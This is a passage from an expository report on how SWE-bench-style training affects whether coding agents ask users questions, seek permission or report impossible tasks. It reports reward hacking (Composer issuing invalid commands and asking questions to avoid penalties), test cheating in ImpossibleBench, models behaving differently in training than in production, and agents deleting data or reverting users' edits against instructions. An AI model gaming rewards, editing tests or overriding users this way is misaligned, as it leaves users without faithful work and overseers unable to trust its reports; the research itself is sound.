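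## Is training in this format the cause?

A coding agent that rarely asks questions may have learned this in training episodes where nobody could answer. It may also have asked few questions before it trained on any repository, or it may be following instructions that discourage them. A direct test would measure how often a model asks about unclear tasks, train it on SWE-bench-style tasks, and measure again. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it suggests that the training format is not the cause.

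### The experiment that would decide it

Researchers who train models on these tasks usually report how many tasks the models solve afterwards. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), for example, reports pass rates on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro for GRPO runs on SWE-Gym with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Each run has 80 training steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step, for a total of 10,240 episodes. A run takes 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or one to two days on a machine with eight GPUs. A study of asking the user could use runs of this size, so the compute required is probably not what has prevented one.

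Such a study would train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of compute. One copy would work alone, as in the SWE-bench format. The other could question a simulated user who knows the full task. The tasks would have to leave out needed information, or neither copy would have a reason to ask. The researchers would then give both copies and the original model clear and unclear versions of the same issues, with a user available. They would run this test in the training harness and in one that neither copy had seen.

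| Result on unclear tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The copy trained alone asks less than before in both harnesses, and the other copy does not | The format teaches a broad disposition not to ask |
| The copy trained alone asks less only in the training harness | The model has learned that this harness has no user |
| Both copies ask less than before | Some other part of the training, such as a penalty for long episodes |
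| All three models rarely ask | The cause lies in earlier training |

The starting model should ask questions at least occasionally, since it can learn little from the reward about questions it hardly ever asks. The researchers could raise the initial rate with a prompt that encourages questions.

They should also repeat each run. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tracks an agent's questions during GRPO in a dialogue task where it has to work out which object a user means. The agent kept asking in every run, but in one it stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 episodes. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that called for two or three. A study with one run could have caught or missed this decline by chance. Three runs of each version would take about 1,000 to 2,400 GPU-hours, plus the computing for the simulated user.

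The study should also record whether the agent's questions bring out the missing detail, because a count of questions would not be enough. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that book restaurants, hotels and trains for a simulated user, and hid some sentences of the user's replies from the agent. When they warned the agent in its prompt that replies might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a gap, but its success rate changed by less than two points.

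### A reward that made an agent ask more

The clearest documented case of a reward changing how often a coding agent asks the user questions comes from Cursor's Composer models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its customers' reactions. The company releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and checks the new version for regressions before releasing it. It can repeat this cycle every five hours.

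Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. When Composer answered a risky request with a clarifying question, it wrote no code that could count against it, so training made such questions more common. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous prompts, but asking more often could always improve its reward, however often it already asked. Jackson and colleagues write that, left unchecked, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

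Cursor has not published the reward, but an example with invented numbers shows how it could have this effect. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. If the user would keep the edit with probability *g*, editing scores 2*g* − 1 on average, so asking is better when *g* is below 0.5. The SWE-bench format, by contrast, does not penalize a failed patch.

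Composer learned a similar way to avoid negative reward through its tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

The Composer case shows that a reward can change how often a coding agent asks questions in real use. It does not show that training without a user lowers the rate, since Composer had real users and the rate went up. More questions are not always better, because some of Composer's were a way to avoid difficult work. Cursor is reporting on its own product, and no outsider has checked the account. Its post describes the fall in editing but not how often Composer asked.

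Jackson and colleagues also explain why most training leaves the user out. They say that models like Composer are trained mainly in simulated coding environments, and that the user is the hardest part to model: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." A language model that plays the user introduces errors of its own, which is why Cursor wanted to learn from real users. Their remarks suggest that commercial developers share this problem with the open projects, though Cursor can speak only for its own methods.

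### Evidence from unanswerable questions

A before-and-after comparison is available for mathematics but not for coding. Shi and colleagues found that all four of the small models they trained declined fewer problems after RL. They had added an instruction to every problem to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the models always had permission to decline.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of four models trained only on mathematics with a reward for right answers, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The models also declined less often on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. After training, they declined between 1% and 16% of these. A reward for right answers can therefore make a model less likely to decline unanswerable questions, even on subjects outside its training data.

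This is some reason to expect the same from a reward for passing tests, which also gives nothing for stopping. But declining is not the same as asking, and the comparison has two further weaknesses:

- Shi and colleagues used the same instruction and the same answer format in training and in testing. Only the subject changed. A coding agent that moves from training to a product may meet a new harness, a new prompt and a person.
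- The models had at most 8 billion parameters and gave single answers, whereas a coding agent can investigate before it decides.

The remedy, mixing in unanswerable problems and rewarding the model for declining them, also carried over to other subjects. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, up from 1% after ordinary training. The smallest model barely improved on unanswerable maths until at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but it fell by ten points on one small set of competition problems.

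*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a similar result with a reward for both declining and then giving a useful clarification. During training, the model declined unanswerable questions more often, clarified them better and answered the remaining questions more accurately. Whether RL makes models less willing to stop therefore depends on which behavior is rewarded and whether the training includes cases where stopping is right.

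### Do habits from this format carry over to other work?

If a model learns not to ask during training, the habit matters only if it carries over to other situations. Two studies have tested how well coding skills carry over from tasks of this kind and reached nearly opposite results.

In the first, *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) tested models trained on SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith on two other kinds of task. In SWT-Bench, an agent writes a test that reproduces a reported bug, and in Commit-0 it builds a whole software library. They compared these models with one trained on their own dataset, SWE-Playground, which uses invented projects and mixes several types of task. The table shows the share of tasks that the 32-billion-parameter models solved.

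| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench | Commit-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% | 9.42% | 6.62% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 3.26% | 7.19% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 3.26% | 9.45% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 13.77% | 7.50% |
| SWE-Playground | 31.2% | 18.12% | 10.42% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the older datasets make agents overfit to a narrow range of tasks. This could be evidence against a general tendency not to ask the user. If learning to fix bugs hardly improves an agent's work on a new library, a habit of working without a user might also be limited to bug-fixing tasks.

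But the models trained on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym got much worse at writing tests, so the training did change their behaviour on a different task. They may have learned to treat every bug report as a request to repair the code, even when the task was to write a test, though Zhu and colleagues did not check this. If so, an agent might similarly treat a user's vague message as an issue to solve alone. SWE-smith's model improved at writing tests, so the format alone can't explain the decline.

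The study used imitation of stronger models rather than RL, and did not count questions. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks with hidden tests and 700 command-line tasks. The reward was the fraction of the requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke an existing feature.

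The model then did better on all six benchmarks they tried. It had trained in a simple harness that only runs shell commands, but it also improved in two unfamiliar harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. In Claude Code, it completed 5 of 20 very long projects instead of 1. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge.

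One of their examples is relevant to asking the user. The original model had to write a solver for a two-dimensional physics problem, assumed that the problem was effectively one-dimensional, and tested its code against data built on the same assumption. The trained model worked out a case with a known exact solution and used it as an independent check. It had become better at questioning its own assumptions, but it did so without help. The tasks favour working alone because they provide no reference solution and no one to consult, so the agent has to produce all the evidence itself.

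If an agent can carry that approach into Claude Code, it could also carry over a preference for resolving doubts without asking the user. This is a guess, because Mehta and colleagues measured success rates and numbers of steps, not how often the agent asked questions. Their task descriptions also listed the requirements in detail, so a question would rarely have helped. The three researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they took their examples from tasks that only the trained model solved.

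The two studies' results may differ because of the training method. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work in which what models learned through RL carried over to new variants of a task, while supervised fine-tuning, the method Zhu and colleagues used, led to memorization. If that holds for coding agents, RL could affect asking more broadly than the supervised fine-tuning results suggest.

### Other reasons an agent might not ask

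Chat training could teach a model to guess rather than ask before it attempts any SWE-bench-style task. Developers usually train a model on conversations before or alongside coding tasks, partly by having people or other models judge which of two replies is better. A judge may prefer a reply that attempts the task to one that asks a question, because the benefit of a question appears only after the user answers it. Measuring the original model in the proposed experiment would show whether this happened.

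In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 missed far fewer unclear issues under the neutral prompt than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. This result also doesn't fit the simple explanation that more coding practice leads to fewer questions. Anthropic may have used more RL on coding tasks for the newer model, but outsiders don't know how much, and other training could have offset its effect.

In the same experiment, firmer wording in the deployment prompt made Sonnet 3.5 ask about most unclear issues without further training, but no wording made Qwen 3 Coder ask. Prompts therefore explain much of some models' behaviour, but not Qwen's failure to ask. That presumably comes from its training, though the experiment doesn't show which part.

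An agent may also ask few questions because the product makes asking awkward. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out that Claude Code already has a tool for asking the user and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but they argue that agents rarely use these at the right time.

The test used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database-query tasks, each with three to five details removed, obscured, or made to contradict each other. Agents could ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which returned the stored answer if a question addressed one of the gaps and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Agents could discover many of the gaps only after starting work, and they could almost never complete a task without asking.

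| Model | Gaps resolved, database tasks | Gaps resolved, software tasks | Software tasks solved with all details given | Software tasks solved with the question tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 23.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 27.0% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 36.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 34.6% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The success rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent that resolves four of five gaps still fails. But even the best model resolved little more than a third of the gaps in the software tasks, although the test gave it a convenient tool for asking the user. Product design therefore can't be the main explanation for these results.

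Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for well-aimed questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between the database and software tasks. This makes it more plausible that a tendency not to ask could also carry over from one kind of work to another.

**Rewards for speed.** Companies also want agents to finish quickly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty based on *x*, a weighted total of the text, tool calls and turns in an episode:

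((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

The constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Each additional unit of effort adds a penalty of (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which shrinks as the episode gets longer. With made-up values of *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the added penalty is 0.5 when *x* is 3 and 0.1 when *x* is 99. If a question counts towards *x*, it adds the largest penalty at the start of a short task, which is when a user might most want to hear it. A penalty like this could discourage questions even if a user were present throughout training. In the proposed experiment, both copies would need the same penalty.

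A model might also learn to work alone only in situations that look like training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell whether it is running in a fake environment or a real one, and that it behaves differently during RL than in production. He was talking about tricks for getting a higher reward, not about asking questions, and he gave no figures. But a model that can detect a simulated environment could also learn that no user will answer its questions there.

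The results from Trinh and colleagues offer a weak test of this idea. Their software tasks look like SWE-bench, so a model that had learned to expect no user in such tasks should resolve fewer gaps there than in database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved fewer, but the two GPT models resolved more. The gaps may also have been harder to notice in one set of tasks than in the other, so the comparison can't show whether training in this format is the cause.

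Cursor tried to make training as similar to real use as possible. It trained Composer 2 in the same harness that customers use, with equivalent tools, and ran a copy of its production servers to support those tools. Cursor also criticizes public benchmarks for describing tasks in too much detail. In its internal benchmark, which comes from its engineers' own sessions, the median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined.

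Besides tests, the company used rewards for communication and coding style to shape Composer 2's behaviour. It also built separate evaluations for ambiguous prompts and for questions the model should answer without editing code. Its main published results cover accuracy and cost, so they don't show how well these measures taught the model to ask the user.

Training in the deployment harness should help skills carry over to the product, but it could also help bad habits carry over. If a developer reproduces the product's prompt and tools but leaves out the user, the agent has no cue that users are absent only in training, so it may work without consulting the user in the product as well. Cursor can correct this with feedback from real users, which a developer who trains only in simulation doesn't have.

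## Does the reward also discourage asking permission or reporting that a task cannot be done?

A reward for passing tests gives an agent even less reason to ask permission than to ask what the user means, because approval doesn't make the code more likely to pass. The agent also gets no reward for reporting that a task cannot be done. If a test contradicts the request, the agent can earn the reward only by violating the request.

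An agent that stops to ask whether it may delete data, or that correctly reports a contradiction between two requirements, scores 0 because it has submitted no working code. An agent that submits a wrong patch and claims that it works also scores 0.

### Asking permission

In the earlier example of the customer-record program, asking which duplicate to keep made the agent more likely to pass. Suppose the agent now knows which one to keep, and the quickest fix is to delete the others from the database for good. This fix passes the tests with probability 0.8. A fix that leaves the database alone and skips duplicates during the export is harder to write and passes with probability 0.6. If users approve the deletion 90% of the time, and each interruption again subtracts 0.05, asking first is worth

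0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.73

Deleting without asking has an expected reward of 0.8. Asking first doesn't raise it, because the agent can expect the same reward if the user says yes and has to use the safer but harder fix if the user says no. The same is true with other numbers as long as the safer fix is no more likely to pass the tests. A developer could therefore add a user who answers every request for permission and still train the agent not to ask.

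To change this, the reward would have to include the harm. If the reward falls by *d* whenever the agent makes a deletion the user would have refused, deleting without asking has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.1*d*, and asking is better when *d* is more than 0.7.

A test-only grade misses most such harm. In set-ups like NVIDIA's, where the tests run in a clean copy of the container, deleting files while working affects the agent's grade only if the deletion is part of the patch. Pass-to-pass tests give some protection, but they don't check whether the agent destroyed a user's unsaved work.

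Products don't rely on training alone to make agents ask permission. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, describes the sandbox in which the coding agent Codex runs commands. By default, the sandbox blocks network access and any edit outside the user's project. If a command can't run inside the sandbox, the user can approve running it without these limits. The harness enforces this rule whatever the model has learned. But an agent can still destroy work inside the project, and the card warns that an instruction as simple as "reset the branch" can lead it to do so.

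### Tests that reject correct work

An agent has a good reason to report a problem when the task itself is faulty, and OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks found many faulty tasks. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions:

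- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that a correct solution doesn't need.
- In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description doesn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often fail. About 82 tasks are faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers have written into their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a working solution with a different function name fails immediately. Another task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The issue describes one missing solution to an equation, but the original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three.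 Models often fix the fault described in the issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1 and included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI presents this as evidence that the model had seen information about the solution in training. It also shows the model filling a gap in the request by inferring what the tests would check.

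OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

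Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The others can reject correct work because their tests are too strict, or because their descriptions leave out something the tests require or point towards the wrong behaviour.

According to OpenAI, the mismatch arises because programmers used the original issues and pull requests to work together, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, which the agent doesn't see.

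### The same fault in training data

A faulty test gives a misleading score in a benchmark, but in training it also changes the model. Suppose the customer issue clearly asks the program to keep the newer record, but the tests require the older one. Out of ten attempts, six follow the issue, two keep the older record, and two report that the request conflicts with the project's documentation. Only the two that keep the older record pass. The group's average reward is 0.2, so GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives those two an advantage of +0.8 and the other eight −0.2. Training therefore discourages the correct patches and the reports equally, and reinforces the patches that disregarded the user.

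When the tests are hidden, as in SWE-bench, the agent can pass a faulty test only by luck or by guessing what a grader would check. In SWE-smith, the failing tests are visible, so the agent can pass them deliberately. But restoring the original code always earns the reward in SWE-smith, so any conflict with the tests would have to come from the model-written issue text.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks it judged have a test that rejects correct fixes. Language models helped judge the tasks, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot fully characterize their biases.

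Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the originals. Filtering the original tasks by pass rate gave no such gain. A pass-rate filter can remove tasks that every attempt fails, but it keeps faulty tasks that a few attempts happen to pass.

The available figures for R2E-Gym cover a larger pool of tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) audited 17,861 training tasks and found 1,233 (7%) whose tests require behaviour the issue never mentions. In another 5,351 tasks, a plausible wrong patch written from the issue alone earns full reward. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) lists R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE among the datasets *Arctic-SWE* repaired. It also audits R2E-Gym, but for tests that accept wrong patches. No similar audit of SWE-smith seems to have been published.

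The 55% and 7% figures come from different methods and definitions of a fault, so they are not directly comparable. Both papers measure the benefit of cleaner data by how many tasks the trained models solve. Their results therefore don't show whether training on faulty tasks makes a model less likely to report a conflict.

### Giving the agent a way to hand the task back

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested how already trained models respond when the tests contradict the request. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks, either by changing one expected result or by adding a check that contradicts an existing one. They kept 349 tasks in each version, after confirming that the original human fix failed the altered tests. A model can pass such a task only by violating the request, so the researchers count every pass as cheating.

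The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, seeing which tests failed after each attempt. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected result had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory checks. In one Django task, where a value had to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text. The Claude models mostly edited the tests.

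The researchers then let agents submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention` if they found an error in the task, which ended the attempt. On the tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on about half of these tasks, was much smaller. Performance on the ordinary tasks dropped by a fairly small amount.

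The original instructions already told the models to stop, so the main change was to add a specific action for stopping. Without it, the harness returned the test results after each failed submission and let the model try again. This small change prevented most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models. The training environments described earlier have a submit tool but no action for handing the task back.

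*ImpossibleBench* doesn't show that training without such an action caused the cheating, because the researchers tested finished models from 2025 and trained none. Two other results also argue against a simple link to SWE-bench-style training:

- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, and most training in this format hides them. An agent in such training has little opportunity to practise these tricks.
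- The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. On a set of short programming exercises with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain any flaw, reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

### When the user edits the code

A user's own edits can also create a conflict. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, analysed the SWE-chat recordings and found that users changed the code themselves in 59.0% of sessions. They then built a benchmark in which a simulated user makes an edit that conflicts with completing the task.

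The main experiment uses 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each one, a separate GPT 5.5 agent that can see the reference solution writes an edit based on a plausible mistake. The edits average seven changed lines. Tan and colleagues ran each task's tests to make sure that no edit solves the task. In 150 of the 192 tasks with a usable edit, the tests still fail after the reference solution is added on top. In the other 42, the reference solution can no longer be applied to the edited code.

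The harness inserts the edit up to three times, when the agent reads or changes the relevant code. Each time, GPT-4o writes a message from a user who sincerely believes the edit is right. The user starts by asking the agent to build on the edit, and by the third message insists that the agent stop reverting it. The agent works through a shell, and the benchmark's usual tests determine the result.

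| Model | Solved alone | Solved with the user's edits | Tasks solved alone that it still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 95.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 90.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 81.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 78.1% |
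| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 60.8% |

The average loss was 7.7 percentage points. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when it worked alone and eighth when the user made edits, so a model's skill at working alone doesn't predict how well it handles a conflicting edit. Small edits that helped with the task changed seven models' results by only 0.1 points on average, which suggests the interruption itself wasn't the problem. In a test on four models, a message without an edit had little consistent effect, while an edit without a message lowered every model's score.

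Tan and colleagues examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 had removed or rewritten the edit in 79.3% of its failures, compared with 15–18% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two MiniMax models. In one Django task, though, Opus 4.8 dismissed the user's messages as an attempt to plant instructions in its input and wrote the correct fix, but the task failed because it left three copies of the user's code in the file.

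On longer tasks, the average loss was 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost nothing on SWE-bench Pro but 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE. Each set has only 25 tasks, so a few tasks can account for such differences.

*SWE-Touch* grades agents the same way SWE-bench does, so an agent can get full credit for quietly reverting the user's edit against the user's explicit request, but gets none if it stops to explain why the edit won't work. The high scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 therefore show that they can finish a task despite a user's mistake, but not whether they consult the user about it. Tan and colleagues did not measure how often agents told the user about the conflict. They suggest that developers have focused too much on benchmarks without a user, but they did not compare models before and after training focused on such benchmarks.

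Users can also be mistaken about the task. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user whose checkout page keeps timing out and who asks the agent to make it retry the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the user would not reveal this, because the user doesn't know it. The agent has to check the logs, and a careful colleague would then report the problem. In 64 tasks of this kind, eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than when they had the full requirements. The benchmark lets agents question the user but scores only the work they deliver.

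### Training with a user whose edits must be preserved

At least one company has put a simulated user into RL for coding agents. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. It therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a "user model" that made conflicting edits during episodes, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. In OpenAI's own test of avoiding destructive actions, the model scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. Scores rose by about as much between the two earlier models, so the new training may not be the only reason for the gain. OpenAI describes the same method for the later GPT-5.3-Codex.

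OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), describes a model that assumed actions were allowed unless clearly prohibited. No published evidence appears to show that SWE-bench-style training caused this behavior, or that it caused the long-running agents in OpenAI's other 2026 reports to act outside their instructions.

The simulated user in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card edits code, but the card doesn't mention it answering questions or approving requests. OpenAI's reward for preserving the user's edits also conflicts with a test-only reward. In *SWE-Touch*, for example, leaving the user's edit in place usually means failing the tests. When an agent can't both keep the edit and complete the task, it should tell the user, but neither reward as described gives credit for that.

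## What happens when a simulated user is put into training?

Training with a simulated user can teach a model to ask better questions, and in several experiments the model also completed more tasks. The two software projects described here left the hidden tests out of training to save computing time, so they don't show what happens when an agent learns from both test results and a user. Experiments in other fields, such as travel booking and financial questions, compare more ways of rewarding a question. An agent can also learn to ask too much, so the results depend heavily on the penalty for each question.

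### Turning a repair task into a conversation

A SWE-bench-style task already contains most of what an interactive version needs. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, converted the tasks in SWE-Gym, and their work illustrates most of the steps:

1. A language model shortens the issue. Sun and colleagues told it to keep at most one key detail, which cut SWE-bench issues from 194 words to 11 on average.
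2. Another model receives the full issue and plays the user. During training, this was GPT-5 Nano.
3. The agent gets an action for messaging the user, in this case a tool called `ask_user`. The harness returns the user's reply as it would return the output of a command.
4. The tests stay the same. They still check details that now appear only in the user's copy of the issue.
5. The developer decides how much each question adds to the reward or subtracts from it.

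One converted task comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The user reported that removing a column from a time series gave a confusing error. The agent spent 14 turns trying to reproduce the error and failed, then asked the user which sequence of operations caused it. The user replied that the error appears after someone changes the list of required columns and then removes one of them. With that answer, the agent wrote the correct fix.

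A simulated user that is given only the issue can't supply the missing details for every task. In the scikit-learn example, it could not tell the agent the exact warning that the hidden test required.

### Training an agent to question the user

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, using a version of GRPO. To save computing time, they skipped the tests and trained the agent on the simpler task of naming the functions in the repository that need to change. One in thirteen training prompts kept the full issue text, so the agent also saw tasks where it had no reason to ask.

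The reward has three parts. The agent earns credit for finding the right functions, for asking questions that are easy to answer, and for respecting the user's stated preference, such as "one question at a time". The simulated user sorts each question by the effort it would take to answer:

- If the full issue contains the answer, the question costs nothing, and the agent earns 0.05 if all its questions are of this kind.
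- If the user has to admit they don't know, the agent loses 0.1.
- If the user would have to read code or look something up, the agent loses 0.5.

An agent that finds every function but asks one question the user can't answer gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 before any adjustment for preferences.

The next table gives results on 488 SWE-bench Verified tasks with shortened issues. The first column is an F1 score, which is high only if the agent names most of the right functions and few wrong ones. The second is the share of sessions that took little effort from the user. A session fails this measure if the agent guesses wrongly without asking. The third covers only sessions in which the agent asked something.

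| Model | Functions found (F1) | Low-effort sessions | Preference respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained on functions only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Trained on functions and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement in finding functions came from the reward for finding them. Adding the rewards for treating the user well changed how the agent asked questions but barely affected its score for the work. Without those rewards, the agent got steadily worse at respecting the user's preferences during training.

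The agent trained on all three rewards asked a question on every shortened issue, up from half before training, and still seldom asked when the issue was complete. This partly carried over to real repairs. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with shortened issues, graded by the tests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and it asked 1.8 questions per task instead of 0.1.

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents in 300 sessions. The trained agent's average overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. It solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the original model and 85% for GPT-5, so people seem to have liked how it worked with them more than its results. Participants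 could see the full issue and the reference solution, which made questions easier for them to answer than for someone with only a vague idea of what is wrong.

### Training a separate model to write the questions

*Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), leaves the coding agent unchanged. A small model called CLARITI reads the shortened issue and writes a set of questions, a simulated user answers them, and a separate coding agent then starts work with the answers. The researchers considered rewarding CLARITI when the coding agent solved the task, but this would have required a full repair attempt for every set of questions and wouldn't have shown which question helped.

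They scored the questions themselves instead, in four stages:

1. The share of questions whose answer is not already in the shortened issue.
2. The share that are specific to this issue, and not a template that would fit any bug report.
3. The share that the user can answer from the full issue.
4. How much the requested information usually matters for solving a task.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that falls below the threshold at one stage gets nothing for the later ones. This order keeps the model from scoring well by asking about things the issue already states. If the issue says that a build fails with exit code 1, for example, the model could ask which exit code the build returns. Any user could answer that, so the question would score well at the third stage if the first had not filtered it out.

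To set the weights for the last stage, the researchers ran a coding agent on 700 shortened issues with different kinds of information missing. Error messages and other details of the failure had the strongest association with success. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the researchers treat the ranking as a trend. CLARITI then trained on 4,000 examples from SWE-Gym Raw, the larger pool of issues behind SWE-Gym. Computing the reward doesn't require running any code, so nobody had to install the software for those issues.

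The test used 250 shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified, with the same coding agent throughout.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
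| CLARITI with all four scores | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI, which has 8 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 while asking about 40% fewer questions. The two differed by only three solved tasks out of 250. The six importance weights also came from the same benchmark as the test, although so few numbers can't carry much information specific to it.

The simulated user could answer only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, nearly the same share as for GPT-5. CLARITI asked fewer questions, so it got roughly one useful answer per task, while GPT-5 got nearly two. CLARITI still did as well as GPT-5, probably because it asked about errors more often (26% of its questions, against 10% for GPT-5).

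Unanswerable questions seem to do harm as well as waste time. Without the answerability score, CLARITI asked 2.5 questions per task, and the coding agent did hardly better than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think the useless exchanges cluttered the agent's input.

CLARITI asks everything before the work starts, so it can't ask about a problem that appears halfway through, as the Astropy agent did.

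### Other ways to reward a question

Work on conversation and question answering uses cheaper tasks, so researchers there have been able to vary the reward more.

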